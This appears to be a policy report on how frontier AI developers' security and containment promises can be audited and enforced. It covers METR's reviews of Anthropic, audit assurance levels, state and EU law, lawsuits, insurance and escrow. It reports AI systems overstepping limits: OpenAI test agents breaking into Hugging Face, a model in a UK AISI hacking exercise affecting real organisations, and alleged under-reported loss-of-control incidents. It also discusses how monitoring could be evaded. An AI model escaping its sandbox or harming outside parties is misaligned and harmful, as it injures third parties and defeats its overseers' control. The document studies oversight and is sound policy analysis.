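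The auditor, not the company's management, should choose whom to interview, and should include junior staff and people who have recently left. Employees also need permission to speak. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, they could make other employees cautious. An interview is still unlikely to expose a spy, who will have prepared for the questions.

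### METR's October review of Anthropic

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, on misaligned models and on AI that speeds up AI research. This was the fullest public test so far of outside checking at a frontier AI developer. METR did not audit Anthropic's protection against theft, but its reviews show what a checker can learn at different levels of access and how much of it the public gets to see.

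Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called their October review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR didn't change any of its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

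Anthropic considered the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models low as of July, and METR's best guess was that this was right. But METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

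The most useful finding for containment came from examples in the confidential version that Anthropic had left out of the public one. They led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and METR could report that conclusion without publishing the examples.

Jurkovic and colleagues could not check whether the internal report was accurate or complete. If Anthropic had left a serious incident out of both versions, a review based on the report alone would probably have missed it.

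### METR's November review

METR had much more access in its next project. According to Bot Mutiny's summary in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. They studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Brinsa says METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

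Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the results, and this time it redacted heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that redactions had happened and indicate whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

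METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but was very uncertain about this. More access had not settled the question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. The public can't tell whether it would have interpreted the evidence the same way.

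METR's accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its public report, Anthropic had said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa notes that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

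The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the company was to the threshold and how unsure it was about which side it was on. In a security audit, the equivalent would be a company announcing that "fewer than 20 people can copy the weights" when it had estimated 19 in a private report and admitted there that the true number might be higher. An auditor who has read both the announcement and the report can tell the public how they differ.

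Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify. McCandlish defended them by saying that the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their research, Brinsa reports. That is a real drawback of disclosure, and Anthropic's refusal to publish research secrets is consistent with a promise to protect them. But Anthropic was also the company being assessed, and it decided which evidence the public could see. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

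Redactions aren't always so heavy. In early 2026, METR assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The November assessment may have been harder to publish because it concerned the speed of research, which rivals would like to know. An audit of how many people can copy the weights would reveal much less, so a developer would have less commercial reason to redact it.

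METR has also disagreed with a company's argument while accepting its conclusion, a distinction that a simple pass or fail would have hidden. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of low risk, though METR agreed with the claim based on other evidence. It later published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

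### Grading how hard someone looked

These reviews differ greatly in how much a company could have hidden from them, but news reports may call them all independent reviews. Researchers have been working on this problem since before frontier safety frameworks existed. In 2020, Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which examined how AI developers could make claims that others can verify. It proposed third-party audits, attack exercises, audit trails and secure hardware, and recommended research on how to conduct and fund the audits.

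Six years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* turned the idea into a detailed proposal that covers both safety and security, and the whole organisation as well as individual models. It introduces four AI Assurance Levels, which rise from an audit with limited time and scope to continuous checking that could withstand deception by the developer.

Readers need to know both how strong an attacker the company could stop (the security level) and how thoroughly someone checked (the assurance level). A claim of SL4 based on documents that the company selected may deserve less trust than a claim of SL3 from auditors who spent three months on site and chose what to inspect. Assurance levels also make it harder to present a brief review as a thorough one.

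At the highest assurance levels, an auditor would have to rule out deception. The auditor couldn't rely on the company's list of computers, because a dishonest company would leave some off. The auditor would need other evidence, such as records of chip deliveries or electricity use, and probably a permanent presence. METR's October review could not have ruled out deception, and Anthropic had the right to refuse requests in the November one.

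Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, has a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because nobody has a settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies don't make standardised claims on the subject that an auditor could show to be true or false. Cotra would like companies to publish the evidence so that others can help develop the standards.

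The objection applies strongly to containment, insofar as containment depends on what a model will try to do. It applies less to protection against theft, where an auditor can count permissions and test locks, and RAND has published detailed lists. A developer could therefore accept a proper audit of its weight security now, while publishing as much evidence as it safely can about how its models behave. Publishing a full description of its monitoring would help a model or an intruder evade it.

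### Who is fit to be an auditor?

Anthropic wants evaluators to be experts in frontier model capabilities and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It is working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face in October. Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into, would have a strong interest in finding containment failures.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it can survive without any one developer's money. But it isn't fully independent, because it can't do this kind of work unless developers give it access. An evaluator that criticises a company too sharply might lose access, and one that hopes for better access next year has some reason to be polite. METR's blunt October review suggests that this pressure hasn't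 silenced it. A contract that guarantees access for several years would reduce the pressure.

The skills needed for a security audit are also scarce. An evaluator may be excellent at testing what a model can do but have no experience protecting a building against spies. An accounting firm may know how to check permissions but not which research tools give access to the weights. The people who know most about attacks by states often work for governments. A good audit team would need all of these skills, so it would probably need people from several organisations.

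AI could do some of the work, as in Anthropic's search of its transcripts. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Such a review may help find mistakes, but a developer's own model is hardly an independent auditor of whether the developer's models are safe.

### The auditor as a way in

Every auditor with deep access is another target for thieves, and one that works for several developers could lose secrets belonging to all of them. Attackers have already targeted METR. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others systematically probed its systems and tried to get internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) said it believed the attackers got no sensitive information in either case. It treated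 both as near misses and spent more on security.

The safest arrangement is for auditors to work on the developer's premises, using its machines, and to take away only their conclusions and an agreed set of notes. They rarely need their own copy of the weights to check who else could make one. The developer should apply its insider rules to the auditors too, including background checks and logging, but managers shouldn't be able to use the logs to find out which employees spoke to them. Working on-site makes it easier for the company to watch and influence the auditors, but that is probably less dangerous than keeping a second copy of everything in a less secure office.

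Outside testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident in a hacking exercise it gave Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as it usually did at the time, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. The institute no longer allows this access by default. A developer that promises containment must therefore make sure its outside testers can contain the model too.

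### Who may test an American model?

In September 2026, a dispute arose over the same institute's access to new models. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which cites Politico. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

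Anthropic appears to have complied. It withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and announced that the model was available only to certain US organisations. It also said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones, as quickly as possible. The institute, which Britain set up in 2023, had no legal right to demand access, because leading developers had let it test their models voluntarily.

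A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. This makes some sense, because a model that is very good at hacking could expose flaws the US government would want to fix first, and each additional organisation with access is another possible source of leaks. But the official also gave a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies", which would apply no matter how well the British institute protected the models.

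The institute mainly tests models and their safeguards, so losing early access wouldn't stop anyone from auditing how Anthropic protects its weights. But a similar request could keep a foreign auditor from seeing a developer's systems, even if the developer wanted the audit. A company that promises outside checks could prepare by naming a second auditor in another country, or a domestic one that its home government accepts. If a government blocks a check, the company could at least promise to disclose, where the law allows, that the check didn't happen and who asked to block it.

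## What could make a security commitment binding?

A developer can change a security policy it wrote itself, so the policy binds the company only if someone else can enforce it. When assessing a law, contract or charter, it helps to ask who can enforce it, what would trigger enforcement, what the company would lose and how the company could escape the obligation.

### The rules in Europe, California and New York

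The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely instead on the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
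|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who enforces it | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Security duty | Name the attackers to be stopped and adopt measures against them | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Much the same as California's |
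| Deadline for reporting incidents | 5 days for a serious security breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU code is the most specific. Companies that sign it agree to keep a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, check the backgrounds of people who could access those weights, and guard against models that try to copy themselves to outside systems. But each company sets its own security goal. The goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for states, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, so a company could try to leave out leading states by arguing that it doesn't expect them to attack. Signing is also voluntary,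 and Meta refused, though it still has to comply with the Act itself.

SB 53's main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must describe how they protect their model weights, but the law sets no minimum standard for that protection, so a company can comply by promising modest security and delivering it.

California's law counts a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a company that lost its best model to a foreign intelligence service might not have to report it. The EU code requires companies to report such a theft within five days. The July break-in at Hugging Face would also be hard to fit into California's definition, because nobody is known to have been hurt. A reporting deadline also can't start until the company knows what happened. Hugging Face shut down the intrusion days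 before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to KQED.

### Rewriting the promise

SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the easiest way for a developer to avoid a commitment is to change its framework. The law then gives the developer 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The EU code requires signatories to send each update to the Commission's AI Office. But Zhu points out that neither the law nor the code requires companies to list every change, and proposes requiring this.

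A company can also spread its commitments across two documents. Anthropic makes its better-known promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy and has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose wording closely follows the Californian law. The framework has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts from the site that hosted them, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them.

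A company can have a legitimate reason to publish both a legal filing and a statement of ambitions, since they have different purposes. But having two documents lets it leave its strongest promises out of the enforceable one. SB 53 limits this a little by banning materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them.

### What the fines are worth

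OpenAI said that its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. A company with that revenue takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine for one violation, about every 26 minutes. If delaying a release costs the company $10 million a day and breaking its framework saves one day, it gains $9 million after paying the fine.

The European fine is large enough to matter. Three percent of $20 billion is $600 million, or 60 days of delay at the same rate. The Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the European market, which could cost a global company far more than the fine. But the Commission has had these powers over developers only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it will use them.

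### How older security rules fared

In a RAND study of seven US security regimes, Mitch and colleagues found that a regime needs an overseer with authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a way to enforce it. When one of these was weak, companies tended to leave gaps in their security.

Self-assessment worked badly in defense contracting and health care. The US Department of Defense at first let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, but audits in 2019 found that some had not even set up multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many contractors now need an outside assessment. In health care, officials who had relied on self-assessments began auditing a sample of organisations and found that many lacked basic protections for patients' records.

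Voluntary standards also worked poorly when nobody could punish those who ignored them. For years, an industry body called NERC oversaw reliability standards for the electricity grid, but some companies didn't fully follow them. Congress gave NERC enforcement powers in 2005, after repeated blackouts, including the grid's largest, in 2003.

Legal authority wasn't enough without staff to enforce the rules. The US health department's rules cover more than a million organisations, but the number of its investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while complaints and breaches rose. The payment card industry used automated scans, but some scanners missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

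The form of the rules also mattered. Detailed instructions are easy to understand and enforce, which one security manager told RAND was their advantage. But a company can follow every instruction and stop thinking about security. The instructions may also not suit the site. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that stores dangerous chemicals. A rule requiring a fence makes little sense on an open campus, where controlling who enters the building would work better.

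The rules for chemical plants avoided this by setting 18 objectives, such as deterring theft, and letting each plant propose how to meet them, subject to an official's review. This approach takes more skilled inspectors, and a plant can argue for too little protection. Even flexible rules can become outdated. The government went more than a decade without updating the chemical programme's cybersecurity guidance. The programme lost its legal authority in 2023.

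Regulators usually gave an organisation a list of faults and a deadline, and reserved fines or the loss of a licence for serious or repeated violations. This seems sensible for AI too, provided the company believes the regulator would impose the harsher penalties. But Mitch and colleagues had little public data on how secure the regulated organisations were, so their study is better evidence about what makes companies comply than about what stops attackers.

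### RAND's options for AI

Mitch and colleagues describe four ways of applying these lessons to AI developers.

| Option | Who enforces it | Strongest penalty | How a developer could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standards | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Suspension of training or deployment | Stay below the thresholds |
| Authorisation to supply federal agencies | The agency that already approves cloud services | Loss of federal business | Stop selling to the government |
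| Industry certification | A consortium | Public loss of the certificate | Refuse to join, or press for easier standards |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Nobody | None | Decline to take part |

They don't recommend one option for all circumstances. The more catastrophic the risk seems, the stronger the case for mandatory standards. Only mandatory standards cover every developer above the thresholds, including those that don't want to take part, which matters if a stolen model would threaten national security.

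Under that option, developers of the largest models would have to defend against states, let government testers try to break in, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The illustrative fine for a critical failure starts at $10 million and grows by $5 million a day. RAND suggests capping the total at perhaps 2 percent of revenue, or $400 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

The $5 million daily fine may be too small, because a company that gained $10 million a day by leaving the fault in place would still profit. The power to suspend training or deployment therefore matters more than the fines, because it removes the incentive to break the rule.

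Thresholds based on training compute also become outdated as algorithms improve. RAND's illustration puts a model in the top tier if its training takes more than 10²⁶ calculations. If algorithms keep improving at their past rate, a developer could train an equally capable model two years later with an eighth as many calculations. That model would be just as dangerous if stolen, but it would fall into a tier with weaker requirements unless the regulator lowered the threshold.

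### California against OpenAI

A developer can also face penalties under older laws that don't mention AI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. He says that the company's promises about safety and security were deceptive and that it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

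California's suit against OpenAI alleges that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public.

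No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and he pointed to the technical and independent reports published since July. OpenAI may have a good explanation for the gap between 80 and 27, such as many of the incidents being trivial. The gap would be harder to explain if the missing incidents resembled the published ones.

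Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's operating company. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be only $400,000. But California courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, after the trial judge counted well over 100,000 violations. If the court counted each misleading statement that reached the public as a separate violation, OpenAI could owe much more.

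The more important request may be for court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. An order could turn a vague promise about monitoring into a precise duty, and a company that ignores a court order can be held in contempt. Facebook accepted a similar order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to settle a case about its privacy promises in 2012. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its revenue the year before, for allegedly violating that order.

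Cases like these may lead companies to promise less. If OpenAI had said nothing about its safeguards, Bonta would have less to call deceptive. Laws against deception therefore work best alongside a law that requires companies to make specific statements.

### The class action

People harmed by a security failure may also sue. Duball, citing Wired, reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that the break-in violated California's computer fraud law, and argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying its models acted autonomously.

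Another California law, AB 316, supports the second argument. Since January 2026, it has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability for harm by arguing that the system caused it autonomously. The plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case. California's computer fraud law was written for people who "knowingly" access a computer without permission, and OpenAI can argue that no employee knew what the agents were doing. The plaintiffs might answer that the company knew it was running agents built to hack. No court has ruled on this yet either.

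They must also show that the break-in caused them a loss. Xinhua reports that Hugging Face said the intruders got into five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data. Compensation might therefore be small.

Liability works better for a break-in like this than for stolen weights. Hugging Face knew it was a victim and soon learned who was responsible. If a criminal used a stolen model to attack a hospital two years after the theft, the hospital might never find out whose model it was. Even if it did, the developer could blame the thief.

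### What a listed company may say about its security

Public investors have also been able to sue Anthropic since its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. American law lets investors recover money if a company misled them about something important, and security is surely important to a company whose main asset is a set of files. Rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 also require listed companies to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risks, and to disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material (that it would matter to a reasonable investor).

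The sums can be far larger than California's fines. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, the Associated Press reported. If its registration documents contained an important false statement about security, and the truth pushed the share price 10 percent below the offer price, buyers in the offering could claim a total of up to about $8 billion. They generally wouldn't have to prove intent to deceive. They can't claim under this rule while the price stays above $83, but people who bought later at a higher price could sue under another rule if they could prove intent or recklessness.

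The SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds suggests that specific security promises carry more legal risk than general ones. Russian hackers had used the company's software to reach its customers, and the SEC sued SolarWinds in 2023 for misleading investors about its security. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, including claims based on general statements that the company cared about security. But the judge allowed a claim about a statement on the company's website that described specific practices, such as its password rules. The SEC dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided whether that statement was fraudulent.

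A developer could therefore say almost anything about its "commitment to security" but should be careful about saying that only 20 people can copy its weights. The legal risk of making specific statements makes them more believable, but it also gives lawyers a reason to remove them. Promises about the future are safer for a company that is already publicly listed. If it says it expects to reach SL4 by 2028 and includes proper warnings, the law usually protects it even if it misses that target.

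Warnings also protect a company more generally. Anthropic's prospectus told investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that security exploits could have real-world consequences, according to a Reuters report that Duball quotes. The company has also said publicly that its current safeguards don't cover some state attackers. If a state stole the weights, an investor who bought shares after reading that would struggle to claim they had been misled. Investor law gives a company a stronger reason to be honest about poor security than to improve it. Any damages would go to shareholders, even if the public suffered most of the harm.

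### Contracts with governments, clouds and customers

A customer can make security a condition of a contract. Governments have done this for decades. RAND's study includes the rules for companies that handle classified information or run cloud services for federal agencies. A supplier that falls short can lose its authorisation. If it falsely claimed to comply, it may be liable under the False Claims Act for three times the government's loss. In 2025 Raytheon and a successor to one of its businesses paid $8.4 million, without admitting liability, to settle allegations that Raytheon had failed to meet the cybersecurity terms of its defence contracts.

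AI developers already sell to federal agencies, which can use several frontier models through approved cloud services. Mitch and colleagues note that developers can supply models this way without applying all the government's security controls to their own development systems. The copy that the government uses may therefore be well protected while an identical copy on a research server is not. RAND's proposal would close this gap by requiring developers to meet security standards themselves before agencies could use their models. For now it is only a proposal, and a developer that found the terms too strict could give up federal sales.

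Cloud companies could do something similar, since they own many of the computers that hold the weights. In principle, one could refuse to serve a developer that hadn't reached SL3. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in the developers they serve, so cutting one off would lose them a customer and hurt their own investment. No cloud company is publicly known to have set such a condition for a frontier developer.

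Business customers already demand contract terms on security, mostly about their own data. A group of large banks could also ask for the right to end their contracts without penalty if an auditor found that too many people could copy the model's weights. A developer that kept its security promises would lose little by agreeing to this. But a bank has no particular reason to protect the world from a stolen model, and may prefer to bargain for a lower price.

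### Insurance

An insurer can require protections before covering a company, and can refuse to pay if the company lied about having them. Cyber insurers commonly ask about multifactor authentication and backups. US law requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance, and the insurers send their own inspectors.

Insurance could give a developer a financial reason to improve its security. Suppose a policy pays $1 billion if someone steals the developer's model weights. If better security cuts the chance of theft from 40 percent a year to 5 percent, the fair annual premium falls from $400 million to $50 million. The developer could then spend up to $350 million a year on the improvement and be no worse off.

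Insurers would struggle to price the risk of stolen model weights, though. They learn about risks from past claims, and a theft that nobody notices never leads to a claim. Policies often exclude war and some attacks by states, and states are the attackers that matter most for the higher security levels. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Either amount is small compared with the harm a dangerous model could do. Insurance that requires a particular security level for model weights remains a proposal.

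### Money in escrow

A developer could also deposit its own money with an independent trustee and lose it if an auditor found that the developer had broken a stated promise, such as that at most 20 people can copy the weights. No frontier developer is known to have done this for security.

The deposit acts as the penalty, so how large it must be depends on the chance of detection. If releasing a model without the promised protection is worth $300 million, and the auditor has a 60 percent chance of noticing, the deposit has to exceed $500 million. An honest company would get its money back with interest. If it could have earned ten percentage points more than that interest by investing the money in its business, the deposit would cost it about $50 million a year.

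A forfeited deposit should go to a charity or a public fund rather than to investors, who might prefer the early release, or to the auditor, who would gain by finding a violation. The contract also needs careful drafting, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a clause meant to punish a breach rather than compensate the other side. A company that broke its promise might use this rule to get its deposit back. The company could reduce that risk by giving the money to a trust from the start, on the condition that the trust returns it if the company keeps its promise.

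Escrow works only if an auditor can clearly tell whether the company kept its promise. An auditor can count the people with access, but would probably have to argue with the company's lawyers over whether its security was "appropriate".

### Charters that are hard to amend

Companies have tried to make promises last by writing them into their legal structure. Before OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated terms with it. California's binding agreement included security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Under the terms published at the time, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety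 and security issues.

This agreement is stronger than an ordinary policy because the company made it with a public official, who would have to release the company from it. But it didn't prevent the break-in less than a year later. A committee that reviews models can miss a badly isolated test, and directors focused only on the mission can still believe that moving quickly serves it. Xinhua lists unfair competition and public nuisance as the grounds for California's suit, not breach of this agreement.

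OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if the directors fail, and courts give directors wide discretion over how to strike the balance. The powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are more concrete, but they can be amended.

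A charter could contain a narrower rule, such as one that bars the company from weakening its published limit on access to model weights without an outside trustee's consent. Directors who weakened the limit without that consent would then be breaking the charter, not just a policy. No frontier developer is known to have adopted such a clause.

### Amodei's plan and its critics

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a federal law that would make some promises compulsory for every leading developer. It rested on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control of the general pace of development. The government could block dangerous training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help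 build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

None of the five principles explicitly covers protection against theft. An auditing requirement could cover it, and embedded evaluators could notice if a developer ignored its own access rules. But Congress would have to specify that the requirement includes protection against theft, because a law about testing models could easily leave out the servers that hold them. Blocking a developer from training models would be a far stronger penalty than any fine in current state law.

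Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry is shaping the rules for its own benefit. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported in September that Sacks had already suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which helped set off the calls for reform, was "orchestrated". *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (Political Wire, 2026) also raised the possibility that the companies want rules that would block new competitors.

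Amodei wrote in a September essay that Anthropic has supported regulation even when this led people to accuse it of regulatory capture. That doesn't answer the charge, since a company seeking an advantage would also keep supporting it. It is more useful to look at whom a rule would hurt. A licence that takes three years and needs 100 lawyers would protect the leading developers from newcomers. A waiting period before using a much stronger model would mostly slow the leaders, because they get such models first. But a general limit on pace might help a company that is already ahead stay ahead. Capture is therefore a good objection to only some versions of the plan. Congress could reduce the danger by not letting developers write the standards alone.

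*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks also argued that AI companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down. This is true, but the argument applies better to ordinary security, such as limiting who can copy the weights, than to slowing down alone in a race.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also distrusts Amodei but worries about the opposite danger. He agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, since leaving the companies unregulated wouldn't fix a problem caused by self-interest.

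### Why Washington prefers self-policing

The administration has so far chosen to rely on the companies. Duball reported after the White House meeting in September that President Trump still opposes federal AI legislation. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. He named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the FTC, which has the most experience of punishing companies for breaking promises to consumers.

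Congress has not filled the gap. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings had run into "political intransigence". Members of Congress have also tried to override the states' AI laws. If they succeeded without passing a federal replacement, SB 53 and the RAISE Act could stop applying, leaving American developers with only older laws and their own promises.

Self-policing does have advantages, because the companies know their systems better than any official does and can change a rule in a day. But RAND's cases are fairly strong evidence that organisations left to assess themselves miss basic protections, even in industries with much less competitive pressure. The policy may also be shifting, since the White House was considering giving the September agreement legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

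### Small firms, outdated rules and foreign rivals

Small firms have reason to fear security rules. Mitch and colleagues report that many businesses with fewer than 50 employees find the cybersecurity rules for defence contractors a serious barrier. A $1 billion secure building would cost 5 percent of a year's revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but a full year's revenue for one that brings in $1 billion.

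It seems better to base the duty on what a model can do, and help small firms with the cost, than to exempt them. Exemption is the usual answer, and SB 53 largely adopts it through a revenue threshold. But a company with little revenue can raise billions from investors and train a dangerous model, and thieves would then have an easy target. To help small firms, RAND suggests giving developers access to government testers and staff vetting. Several small companies could also share one secure site.

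The chemical programme's old guidance strongly supports the objection that rules become outdated. House Speaker Mike Johnson similarly said that advances in technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of a congressional task force on AI, Duball reports. This is a good reason to keep lists of software out of a statute, but a weaker reason to have no statute, because Congress could require protection against named classes of attacker and let a regulator update the measures every year. The regulator would need enough skilled staff to do this, which several of the regimes RAND studied lacked.

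One objection is that strict rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. Whether this is right depends on how much the rules slow development and how much theft they prevent. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and a theft would wipe out that lead. If better security cuts the chance of theft from 40 to 10 percent a year, it saves an expected 1.8 months of the lead a year. A rule that slowed research by 10 percent would lose about 1.2 months a year, so the United States would still gain. If the rule slowed research by 20 percent, it would lose 2.4 months a year and help rivals.

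The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the objection is weak against measures that cause little disruption and stronger against the most disruptive ones. It is stronger still against limits on the pace of development, which slow a country's companies without making their models harder to steal. Amodei proposes seeking an understanding with China on AI safety while keeping restrictions on exports to it. If those restrictions work, American companies can lose some time and still stay ahead, but stolen weights would give China the results of computing it couldn't buy. A government that relies on export controls therefore has a particular reason to insist on security.
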